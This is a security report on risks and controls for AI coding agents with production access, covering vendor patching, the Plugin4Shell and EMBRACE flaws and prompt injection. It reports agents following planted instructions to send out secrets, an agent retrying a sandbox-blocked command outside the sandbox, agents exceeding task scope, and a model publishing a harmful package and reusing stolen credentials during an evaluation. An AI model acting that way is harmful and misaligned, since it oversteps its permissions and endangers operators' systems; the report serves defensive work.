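# Security controls for AI coding agents with privileged access to production systems

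## How coding agents come to hold production access

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and call other services to finish a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. Earlier code assistants returned text and left a person to decide where to put it, but an agent makes the change itself, with whatever permissions the machine or its user has.

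Those permissions often extend to production systems, the live systems that customers or the business depend on, as opposed to development or test copies. Privileged access means permission to read secrets, change or delete live data, alter infrastructure or release code. An agent usually gets this access through a credential, a password, key or token that proves identity to a system and carries permissions. The vendor is the company that makes and updates the agent, and the operator is the organisation that deploys it and decides what it can reach. When someone publishes a security flaw in an agent, the operator can install the vendor's fix alone, or can also change what the agent can reach, who reviews its work and how closely anyone watches it. Whether the fix alone is enough depends a good deal on how the agent got its access.

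### The working loop

A model alone can only produce text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes it text, carries out its actions and enforces permissions. The steps below follow Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* and developer documentation. Other vendors' agents work in much the same way.

1. A developer types a request, or an automated job supplies one.
2. The harness gathers text for the model: the request, the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any instruction file in the project.
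3. The model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. A tool request might name a file to open or a command to run. Nothing on the machine has changed yet.
4. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, and may stop to ask the user.
5. If the request passes, the harness carries out the action.
6. The harness adds the result to the model's text and the cycle returns to step 3. It ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

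Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a request to fix the failing tests for one source file. The model first requests the test command, and the output shows three failures. It then opens the source and test files. In the third turn, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In its final message, it reports the fix. Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool requests. The loop runs until the model stops, unless the operator caps the number of turns or the spending.

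The settings determine how much the check in step 4 catches. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, rules that deny an action override rules that ask the user, which override rules that allow it. These rules apply on top of a permission mode. Manual mode asks the user before file edits and most commands. Auto mode, the default for terminal sessions in recent versions, sends most actions to a second model, which blocks those it classifies as risky and allows the rest without asking the user. When an action is refused, the model receives the refusal as the result of its request and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue.

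The model has no permissions of its own. In step 5 the harness acts with the permissions of the account and machine it runs on, regardless of who set them up or why. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) of Microsoft calls this ambient authority, meaning the credentials, network access and operating-system rights that a tool picks up from its surroundings. Goel argues that the risk comes from this authority exceeding the minimum the task requires. On this account, an agent can do serious damage even when all the software involved works as designed.

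### Four routes to privilege

The most direct route to production access is for a developer to start the agent in a terminal, where the harness runs under the developer's own account. Claude Code can then run any command the developer could. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, Copilot's command-line agent keeps to the current directory and asks before it changes a file or runs a command. Those approval prompts are the boundary, and GitHub warns that if the user turns on automatic approval, which removes them, the agent can run any command the user could. Claude Code's project boundary in manual mode also depends on a prompt. Anthropic notes that a command, once the user approves it, can write anywhere the user's account can.

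A coding agent gets access to the credentials of the account it runs under. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details of the company's Amazon cloud environment and used the session the engineer had already opened from the command line. The anecdote comes from a deployment by HYPR, which sells a product for this problem, but it involves nothing unusual, since a command-line login works for any program that runs under the same account.

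Coding agents can also gain production access by running in a build and release pipeline, the automated system that tests code and puts it into production. Claude Code has a non-interactive mode for this setting, which takes a single prompt, runs and exits. Nobody is present to answer questions, so the operator has to decide in advance what the agent may do. Anthropic advises using the mode that bypasses permission prompts only in pipelines, containers and other isolated environments. But a pipeline that releases code has to hold credentials for production, even if it is isolated from a developer's laptop.

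An agent can also use a pipeline's keys without running inside the pipeline. Goel describes an agent in a restricted container that can start a pipeline job, which then runs with production credentials and deployment permissions that the container lacks. Goel therefore treats pipelines as a means of amplifying privilege.

Vendors also host agents on their own servers and give them an identity there. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent commits code under its own name and lists the developer who assigned the task as co-author. Only people with write access to the repository can start it. It can push to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own pull request, which a person reviews. By default, the repository's automated workflows also wait for a person's approval, but an operator can turn this requirement off. Other vendors' agents, including Claude and Codex, can also work directly in GitHub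 repositories. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extended the automatic security scans used on Copilot's code to code from these agents.

A hosted agent tends to start with narrower access than one on a laptop, and the operator then widens it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub credential never enters the virtual machine where the agent works, but the session's pushes still carry the GitHub access that the user connected. If that access can bypass a branch's protection rules, the session can too. Operators can also widen an agent's access by connecting it to a private network. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the networking company Tailscale as saying that OpenAI's Codex Cloud, when connected to a company's private network, "could reach nearly everything" there by default.

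The remaining way for agents to get production access is through connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for linking AI tools to outside services, and an MCP server is a program that uses it to give the model extra tools, such as tools for querying a database or editing a ticket. An agent can use an MCP server to change a remote system without holding that system's password, because the server acts with access that the user has delegated. Operators may struggle even to list these connections, because Claude Code can load servers from a project's configuration file, from plugins and from the user's online account. Checking only the project file will miss some of them. Anthropic checks connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not audit the security of any MCP server.

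BeyondTrust, a security software company, measured coding-agent use on its customers' computers. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports that 85% of the coding-agent users observed had at least one MCP server configured. Those users had 4.35 different servers on average, and one had 36.

In the same research, agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt. The figure counts requests, so it can include commands that failed or that the harness refused. The data come from customers of one security vendor, which sells a product for controlling coding agents, and these customers may not resemble developers in general. The average also gives a harmless directory listing the same weight as a command that deletes a database. Still, it suggests that a security team cannot determine what an agent did from the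 developer's prompt alone.

### One failing test, and everything within reach

A hypothetical developer at an online shop asks an agent on a laptop to fix one failing test in the checkout code. The developer has signed in to the company's cloud account, keeps a file of production passwords in the project folder, and has connected the agent to an issue tracker and the live database. Heaton describes such password files as common. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that Claude Code starts with no file restrictions, so a shell command can reach protected data and authentication keys. The table assumes that the agent runs under the developer's account and that the harness allows its commands.

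| Item | What the agent could do | What the fix needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout source and test files | Read, change, delete | Read them and change one or two |
| Rest of the project and its history | Read, change, delete | Read some files |
| Project instructions and agent settings | Read, change | Read |
| File of production passwords | Read, change, delete | Nothing, if the test uses dummy values |
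| Other projects and personal documents | Read, change, delete | Nothing |
| Keys for logging in to servers | Read, use | Nothing |
| GitHub token | Push code, perhaps starting a release | Nothing; the developer can push the fix |
| Signed-in cloud session | Whatever the developer's role permits | Nothing |
| Token for publishing packages | Release software in the developer's name | Nothing |
| Local test database | Read, change | Read, change |
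| Public package library | Download and install code | A download, if a component is missing |
| Live database, through MCP | Whatever the connection permits | Nothing |
| Issue tracker, through MCP | Read and edit tickets | At most, read one ticket |
| Internal company network | Contact any server the laptop can | Nothing |
| Vendor's model service | Exchange text with the model | The same |

One project folder, one test command and a test database cover nearly all of the right-hand column. The agent can reach the production password file, the login keys and the cloud session only because the developer uses them for other work. A sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach, removes some of this unneeded access, depending on its defaults. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox by default let commands write only to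 the project folder but read the whole computer apart from certain directories. Narrower credentials and permissions can remove more of the unneeded access.

Excess permissions matter more because an agent may use them even when its task doesn't require them. Goel tested this on a small scale with a purpose-built agent running GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model now well behind the current ones. The agent had five tools, and Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards, counting the runs in which it went beyond the scope of its task. In a task that required only reading and writing files, the agent used the shell in 40% of runs. In a scenario with secrets stored in the environment, it accessed them in every run. With only ten runs per scenario and one experimental agent, the test gives little indication of how often a commercial product would do the same.

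### Three causes of harm

A flaw in the harness is the cause that most resembles an ordinary software security problem. A vulnerability is a defect that lets someone do what the software ought to prevent. Disclosure is the publication of a vulnerability, often with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which vendors, operators and researchers use to refer to the same flaw. A patch is a vendor's update that removes or narrows a specific flaw.

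SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that BeyondTrust had found a vulnerability in how Codex processed branch names. The vulnerability allowed commands to run in the container where Codex carries out a task, and in testing the researchers extracted the GitHub token that Codex used there. The flaw was in the vendor's own code, so the vendor could correct it.

Prompt injection can do damage even without such a defect. An attacker plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a code comment or a tool's output, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. The model receives this material in the same body of text as the developer's request, which is a large part of why the problem persists after individual patches. Some of the material arrives through routine work. BeyondTrust found that about half of the skills (packaged instructions that often include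 code) on its customers' machines had come bundled with a code repository.

Vendors and researchers do not always agree that a successful injection is a vulnerability. Heaton describes a test in which the security firm Adversa AI had Copilot's command-line agent, running without stops for approval, read a web page. The contents of a file of production secrets reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later. GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability, arguing that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. When a vendor takes this position, an operator may have no CVE to track or patch to install.

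The agent can also make a mistake without an attacker or a defect in the harness. The model may misread the request or choose a command that does more than the task requires. Microsoft acknowledges that accidental file deletion by AI assistants "can happen" and points administrators to a setting that controls which terminal commands run without approval. A vendor can train a more careful model, but these mistakes don't come from a single flaw that a patch could remove.

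Whether a user can undo an agent's mistake depends on what the agent changed. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. These copies generally do not cover files changed by shell commands, and they do not cover databases, outside services or deployments.

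## What vendor patches repair and what they leave

A vendor's patch usually begins when a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, which decides whether to accept the report. If it does, it writes a fix and releases a new version of the agent. Someone then publishes the flaw, and each operator has to install the new version on every machine that runs the agent and check that the old one is gone. The process can fail at any of these steps. Even when it succeeds, the patch changes only the vendor's software. The agent keeps whatever access the operator gave it, and an attacker who has already copied a key still has it.

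### From private report to verified fix

Some reports get no further than the vendor, such as the disputed one about Copilot's command-line agent. A vendor can also respond differently to two reports of the same flaw. The firm Forever Security reported a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application on 23 July 2026, and another firm, Noma Security, filed an equivalent report the next day. Anthropic at first declined Forever's report but accepted Noma's, according to KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026).

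A vendor can also choose not to patch a flaw. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google will not fix the flaw of that name in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, because it is retiring the product. Operators who still run Gemini CLI therefore need to move to another tool.

A vendor may release a fix without announcing it. The maker of the AI code editor Cursor fixed a serious flaw on 1 October 2026 without publishing an advisory or saying which version contained the fix. Developers who installed every update still got the fix, but operators that test updates before rolling them out had no reason to hurry this one and no version number to check their machines against.

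Whether a patch gets installed depends on where the agent runs. Some agents update themselves on a laptop. In a build and release pipeline, the operator may pin the agent to one exact version in a configuration file so that every run behaves the same way. The pipeline then keeps using the flawed version until someone edits that file. A contractor's own laptop may be missing from the company's inventory, in which case nobody knows it needs the update. If the agent is a code editor extension, it has its own version number, and updating the editor can leave the old extension in place.

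Sometimes the outdated code is inside the vendor's product, where the operator cannot replace it. The security site Secure Blink wrote that the AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf shipped with an old browser engine that had at least 94 known flaws. Fixes already existed, but users depended on the vendors to build them in. Cursor called the report out of scope, and Windsurf did not respond.

The last step, verification, is easy to skip because a closed ticket looks much like a finished repair. *Vicarius finds 79% hit by known vulnerability incidents* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 300 IT and security professionals in the United States and Britain, in which 75% of responses to critical vulnerabilities led to an administrative action, such as opening a ticket, rather than directly to a fix. Some of those tickets presumably led to fixes later, and Vicarius, which ran the survey, sells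 software for fixing vulnerabilities. Still, a ticket only records that someone asked for the work. To verify that a coding agent has been patched, the operator has to check which version each machine is running, including in sessions that started before the update, because a running program generally keeps using its old code until someone restarts it.

### Plugin4Shell

Plugin4Shell affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman disclosed it on 17 September 2026 in AIR's *Plugin4Shell* and rated it high severity. AIR sells security products for agent add-ons.

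The flaw was in how the agents installed plugins, which are add-ons that can bundle skills, commands and scripts. A marketplace can tie each plugin to one reviewed snapshot of its code, identified by a 40-character commit hash. The agents requested the approved snapshot but never checked that they had received it, so anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could get an agent to install different code while the agent reported a normal installation. The victim did not have to click anything. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A harmless plugin could therefore turn malicious after the developer had installed it.

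AIR reported the flaw to the vendors in June. According to Constantin, Claude Code has had a fix since version 2.1.179 and Codex since version 0.146.0. As of 21 September, four days after the disclosure, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google pointed Gemini CLI users to a newer product, Antigravity.

The repair makes the agent compare a downloaded plugin with the approved snapshot and stop if they differ. Constantin describes this as a one-line change. Installing it can completely fix a flaw this well defined, because the patched agent makes the missing check every time, whether or not the developer is paying attention.

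Operators had no good substitute for that check. The most careful had pinned each plugin to the code they had reviewed, but the flaw defeated that precaution. AIR argues that a marketplace could not fully solve the problem either. It could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain code-hosting services, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI. AIR states that customers of its own marketplace and filter were unaffected, so some products outside the agent apparently offered protection. An operator without such a product could stop using plugins, or turn off their automatic updates and accept that useful fixes would also arrive late, but neither measure would make the agent check what it installs.

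The check also matters because plugins and skills change owners. In earlier research, AIR described the takeover of repositories behind 925 skills already in use, which affected 134,000 agents. A working check prevents a repository's new owner from replacing code that a marketplace has already approved.

But a patched agent will still install a harmful plugin if it is the one the marketplace approved. Trent cites two studies of how common harmful add-ons are. The security company Snyk found critical issues, which include exposed secrets as well as malware, in about 13.4% of the skills it examined. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or fewer than two in a thousand. The second figure is probably a better guide to how common deliberate attacks are, although it counts only confirmed cases.

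The patch also does nothing for a plugin that isn't pinned to a specific commit, because the agent has nothing to compare it with. Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plugins that install this way. Reinstalling one fetches whatever code is on the repository's main branch at that moment. None of the components runs in a sandbox, and each has all of the user's permissions. Even after the patch, a plugin can delete a production database if the user can.

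### Five embedded browsers

Six weeks after Plugin4Shell, Forever Security published flaws in five tools under the name EMBRACE. The state of repair varied widely among the five. Each tool has a built-in browser, which developers and agents use to preview a web application or read documentation. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) lists three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a web page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser itself controls what the address bar shows. The vendors had relaxed their built-in browsers to make them more useful to the agent, and in each tool one of these rules failed.

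The table shows the position at the end of October 2026, as Zorz and KIberblick describe it. VS Code is Microsoft's code editor.

| Tool | What a page or file could do | Reported to vendor | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read files across the computer and send them out | 27 July | No fix; OpenAI told *The Register* that it was working on one |
| VS Code | The same | 10 September | Microsoft declined the report; no fix |
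| Claude Desktop | The same | 23 July | Anthropic declined this report, then accepted Noma's; unclear whether it has released a fix |
| Cursor | Lead the agent to run a command, after one keypress by the user | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, without an advisory |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address to the user and the agent | Already fixed before a report | Fixed in version 1.1.29 on 13 October |

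The file-reading flaws required the developer to click once on a link to a local page. On Forever's test machine, the researchers collected server login keys, package-publishing tokens and files of application secrets. In Cursor, an attacker could have started any program with the developer's privileges, though success depended on which model the agent used. In Forever's test, Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, and the agent then retried it outside the sandbox. KIberblick notes that the research also serves as advertising, because Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, but considers the technical details well documented.

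Microsoft rejected the VS Code report because the editor already has a safeguard, the Workspace Trust prompt, which asks developers whether they trust a project folder. Microsoft has a point, since a developer who trusts a project has often agreed to let its build scripts run, and those scripts can read files too. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, replies that an AI tool is unusable in a project the developer has not trusted, so everyone accepts the prompt and it "provides zero protection to the user."

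VS Code's design gives some support to Weizman's side. The editor is designed to confine a local page to its project folder, and Forever found a gap in this limit. If trusting a folder meant agreeing that its pages could read the whole disk, there would have been little reason to build the limit. Whoever is right, an operator whose vendor takes Microsoft's position will not get a patch and has to decide alone whether the risk is acceptable.

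Operators could not have patched everything at the end of October. KIberblick checked the release notes for VS Code 1.144.0 and Codex 0.166.0, released on 28 and 29 October, and found no matching fix in either. A company that lets its developers choose among these tools would have had to track five separate vendor responses, and Cursor's did not include a version number.

In the meantime, operators could use compensating controls, which reduce the risk from a flaw that nobody has patched or can patch. KIberblick suggests opening unfamiliar local pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts them much more, and keeping tokens in a password manager or secret store instead of plain files. Moving the tokens leaves a malicious page with less to steal, whatever flaw it uses. The browser advice works only if each developer remembers it when clicking a link the agent offers.

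The fixes that vendors did release did not change the tools' ordinary access. Cursor's update stopped web pages from using that route into the agent, but the agent can still read web pages and run commands under the developer's account. Copilot's update corrected the address that the browser displays, but it doesn't affect what the agent does with text from a page whose address is genuine.

### How quickly organisations install fixes

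The most widely cited figures on patching come from Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The 2026 edition covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). For the first time in the report's 19-year history, attackers got into networks more often by exploiting vulnerabilities than by using stolen credentials.

Vulnerability exploitation accounted for 31% of breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, contributed data to the report. The figures on repair concern the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains it. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws in 2025, down from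 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. (The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the same two numbers but calls them means.)

The 43-day figure probably makes patching look faster than it is, because it presumably covers only the repairs that organisations completed. If it also covered flaws that organisations never finished fixing, it would be hard to reconcile with a completion rate of 26%.

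Part of the explanation is that the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security. Qualys, another security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records from four reporting cycles. Writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) says defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on attackers' use of AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. In an announcement republished by Barchart, Verizon advises organisations to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds software flaws faster.

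Other data suggest a large backlog. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports on 1,293 firms examined by the security company Detectify, and says that between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. These percentages make repairs look slower than they are, because a flaw that a firm fixes in two days will rarely appear in a snapshot of open flaws, while one that the firm ignores will appear in every snapshot for years. The data show that firms leave many serious flaws open for a long time, but not how long a typical repair takes.

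None of these figures measures coding agents separately. The closest is Tenable's comparison of product categories, in which development tools had the highest share of machines still unpatched against KEV flaws. That category can include software very different from a coding agent, and an agent that updates itself on a laptop may do much better than the average. But an agent pinned to one version in a pipeline stays unpatched until someone changes the configuration, tests the result and releases it, much like other software that people update by hand.

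### How much time attackers leave

The security company Rapid7 reported in October 2026 that attackers were exploiting high-severity vulnerabilities within three days on average. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from Rapid7's research on the third quarter. The median repair time is 43 days, which suggests that attackers often start well before many organisations finish patching.

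The comparison is rough because attackers' speed was measured on the flaws they chose to exploit, and defenders' speed on a different set of flaws from an earlier period. Many vulnerabilities also carry little immediate risk. When CISA applied a new ranking method at one large US government agency, only 1% of the vulnerability instances fell into the most urgent group, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). An operator needs a way to identify the few patches that cannot wait, but it does not need to install every patch within three days.

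Automation makes those few more pressing. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, concerns attack tools that use language models to carry out stages of an intrusion. CISA says it has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The tools let attackers work faster and go after more organisations, using the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities as before.

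That last effect may matter most for small operators. A company that left a flaw open for a month might once have escaped attack because no attacker thought it worth the effort, but automation makes this less likely. The change is still at an early stage, since Rapid7 found in the same October report that people still drove most of the attacks it tracked.

CISA's alert is mainly about systems that attackers can reach over the internet. A coding agent on a laptop usually isn't one of them, so an attacker has to reach it through something it loads, such as a plugin, a web page or a project's files. The three-day figure may therefore overstate the speed of attacks on agents, and nobody appears to have measured that speed directly. But an attacker using a flaw like Plugin4Shell does not have to find each laptop, because the agents fetch the plugin themselves.

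Whether a patch is released before or after a flaw is published also affects how much time an operator gets. Anthropic and OpenAI had already fixed Plugin4Shell when AIR published it, so their customers could close the flaw that day, and some had probably already installed the fix without knowing it. The EMBRACE details for Codex and VS Code came out while the flaws were still open, so even operators that patch promptly could not close them by updating.

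In such cases, CISA advises organisations to remove the affected system or add compensating controls. Removing a coding agent is often more practical than removing a payment server, since developers can switch to another agent or work without one for a while. In the alert, CISA also asks organisations to limit permissions, divide their networks, collect logs centrally and rehearse their incident response, whether or not their patches are up to date.

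### Stolen keys and altered files

A patch replaces the vendor's code on the operator's machine, but it does not invalidate tokens that an attacker has already copied from that machine. The service that issued a token will accept it from the attacker as it would from the developer until the token expires or someone revokes it.

Trent describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security evaluation that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's defences removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to reach further systems. Removing the package prevented new downloads, but it could not take back credentials that had already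 left the scanner.

In September 2026, the security company Mandiant reported an intrusion that did more lasting damage. According to Trent, an attacker took over an active coding assistant session at a software provider, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. Malware from that package collected GitHub tokens, source code and secrets from the company's repositories. The attacker then released a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud, which reached about 100 internal repositories and poisoned one of the company's own packages. An update to the coding assistant would not have cleaned those repositories or warned anyone who had installed the company's package.

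Malware can also change the agent's settings. Trent reports that malware from the Shai-Hulud family has altered the settings of Claude Code and VS Code so that the malicious code runs again when a developer starts a session or opens a folder. These settings are stored outside the package that brought the malware in, so removing the package leaves the changes in place. Updating the agent may also leave them in place, because updates normally preserve a user's settings.

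A patch also doesn't undo anything else the attacker changed before it was installed, such as a new user account, a row in a live database or a commit that has already gone into production. The operator has to find these changes before undoing them. For the most dangerous flaws under active attack, a CISA directive from June 2026 requires US federal agencies to look for signs of a break-in as well as install the patch.

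### When the exposure ends

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example also runs a coding agent on its build server, where the agent can read a key to the company's cloud account. On day 0, a researcher publishes a flaw in the agent. The dates in the table are invented, except for the three-day delay before the attack, which follows Rapid7's average.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −90 | A researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor |
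| −10 | The vendor releases a fixed version, and the developers' laptops update themselves |
| 0 | The researcher publishes the flaw |
| 3 | An attacker exploits it on the build server, which still runs a pinned older version, and copies the cloud key |
| 12 | The team changes the pin, installs the fix and closes the ticket |
| 26 | An engineer notices activity in the cloud account that no job explains |
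| 27 | The team revokes the key and issues a new one |

The attacker had a working key for 24 days, from day 3 to day 27. The shop's patching records would show the problem as solved on day 12, when the patch was installed, but the key worked for another 15 days. The exposure ends once the fix is installed on every affected machine and every exposed key has stopped working, which in this case was day 27.

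Faster patching would have protected the key only if it had come before the theft. Updating the build server on day 2 would have made the attack fail. Updating it on day 4 instead of day 12 would have stopped further thefts through the same flaw, but the attacker would still have had the key until day 27. After the theft, the exposure depended on how soon someone replaced the key. The team could not have known on day 12 that the key had already been stolen, so there is good reason to replace any keys that a vulnerable agent could read, even without signs of theft.

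If the team had instead replaced the key on day 5 but left the unpatched agent running until day 12, the flaw would have stayed open for another week. If the new key was also on the build server, the attacker could have copied it too, and the team would have had to replace it again. It is usually better to install the fix, or take the agent offline, before issuing new keys. The team also has to revoke the old key, because creating a new one does not necessarily disable it.

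This assumes that the attacker only copied the key. If the attacker also used it on day 4 to create a second account in the shop's cloud, that account would still work after day 27, and the exposure would continue until someone found the account.

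## Why planted instructions remain a risk after patching

The Plugin4Shell fix worked because programmers could add a check that the agents lacked. No comparable check exists for prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions planted in material it reads. A fully patched agent still has to read web pages, tickets, code comments and error messages to do its job, and strangers write some of them. A vendor can make the model less likely to obey planted instructions, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

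### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The harness can label parts of that sequence as the vendor's instructions, the developer's request or the contents of a file, but the labels are tokens too. Training makes the model give some parts more weight than others, and this usually works. But nothing in the model enforces the distinction, so a sentence in a file can still affect the model as if the developer had typed it.

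In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against treating prompt injection as a familiar kind of bug. David C had noticed that many web security specialists assumed it was like SQL injection.

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose the online shop's search box pastes whatever a customer types straight into an SQL query. A customer who types database commands instead of a product name may get the database to run them. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the customer's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to look up, even if it contains commands. Doing this for every query removes the vulnerability.

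In David C's example of prompt injection, a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV against the job requirements, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV instructing the model to approve it. As with the search box, data has become an instruction. But the recruiter has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because the model has no separate channel for text that it must never treat as instructions.

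Researchers are trying to detect injected text, train models to prioritize real instructions, and mark which text is data. David C considers all three worth pursuing, but says they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction built in. Marking outside text makes attacks harder. Blocking known phrases is much less effective, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

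David C prefers to compare the model with a "confused deputy", a high-privilege program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". The operator therefore has to assume that some attacks will succeed, and plan for whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the shop's developer, that access includes the live database and the signed-in cloud session. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the business could not tolerate that damage.

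The history of SQL injection is also discouraging. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, even though programmers had a complete fix available. Operators of coding agents have no complete fix for planted instructions.

Vendors acknowledge the problem. In its bug bounty rules for Copilot, GitHub says it knows about injection through issue descriptions, comments and repository files, and it lists prompt injection as ineligible for a reward. In describing its security principles for agents, GitHub also says the easiest way to stop an agent from leaking sensitive data is not to give it access to that data, which assumes the model will sometimes be misled.

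### The Copilot CLI dispute

In October 2026, Adversa AI published a test of Copilot's command-line agent running in autopilot mode, without approval prompts. According to Heaton, a web page made the agent send out production secrets using instructions disguised to get past safety filters, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

The result depended heavily on the model. One model followed the planted instructions in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. Copilot has a setting called Auto that chooses the model for the user. Adversa points out that a user who leaves this setting on doesn't see which model is handling the session. Two developers with the same version of the agent and the same settings could therefore face quite different risks.

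GitHub's refusal to treat this as a vulnerability, which it explained to *The Register*, follows its general policy. *Raising the bar*, GitHub's explanation of how it judges bug reports, places the security boundary at "the user's decision to trust that content" when an attack needs the victim to seek out an attacker's material. It lists prompt injection through content the user chose to give an AI tool as a shared responsibility.

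GitHub's position has some merit. The developer had turned off the approval prompts, which GitHub describes as the boundary for this agent. The developer could also have restricted the tools, file paths and web addresses available to Copilot's command-line agent. And if GitHub counted every successful injection as a vulnerability, it could never fix them all.

A user who asks an agent to read a page has not authorised it to follow instructions on that page. The agent's trust prompt does not give that authorisation either. GitHub explains that the prompt asks whether the user trusts the files in a directory and its subdirectories, so answering yes does not cover web pages. The Auto setting further weakens GitHub's case, because the user cannot knowingly accept the risk when the product chooses the model and that choice determines whether the attack works.

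GitHub's policy is especially awkward for security work. *Raising the bar* treats asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code as an example of deciding to trust that code, yet people often request the analysis because they don't trust it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks*, reports that researchers at the AI Now Institute built a working demonstration of the way common AI tools used for security could backfire. Telling users to give such tools only trusted material would defeat the tools' purpose.

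In a build and release pipeline, there may be no user making a choice. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes researcher Aonan Guan's findings on three tools that work with GitHub's automated workflows: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each reads pull request titles, issues and comments as part of its task, and none could reliably tell legitimate content from injected instructions. Guan showed that attackers could use such instructions to steal keys and access tokens. On a public project, almost anyone can write an issue, and the agent may read it before any employee does.

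All three companies paid Guan bounties, according to The Next Web, but published no advisories and assigned no CVE numbers. The payments suggest that the vendors thought the reports had value, but an operator who relied on advisories would not have learned which tools were exposed.

Under GitHub's bounty rules, a report that begins with an injection can still qualify if it shows the agent reaching something outside its assigned repository, or its changes landing without the review that the repository requires. GitHub therefore accepts responsibility for the limits around the agent, but not for injected text misleading the model. That division seems sensible for a hosted agent, which has firm limits. It gives less protection on a laptop, where the limit was an approval prompt that the user has switched off.

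GitHub has the better argument when a developer turns on autopilot and sends the agent to an unfamiliar site, but its argument is weak when the agent is designed to read strangers' comments. Operators have no patch in either case. Heaton advises keeping confirmation prompts on when the agent reads anything from outside, and selecting a model instead of leaving the choice to Auto.

### Low success rates and repeated attempts

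Adversa's 50% success rate is high. Even if a vendor trained a model that followed planted instructions in only 1% of attempts, the agent's safety would still depend on how many attempts it encountered.

Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, independent of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

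| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

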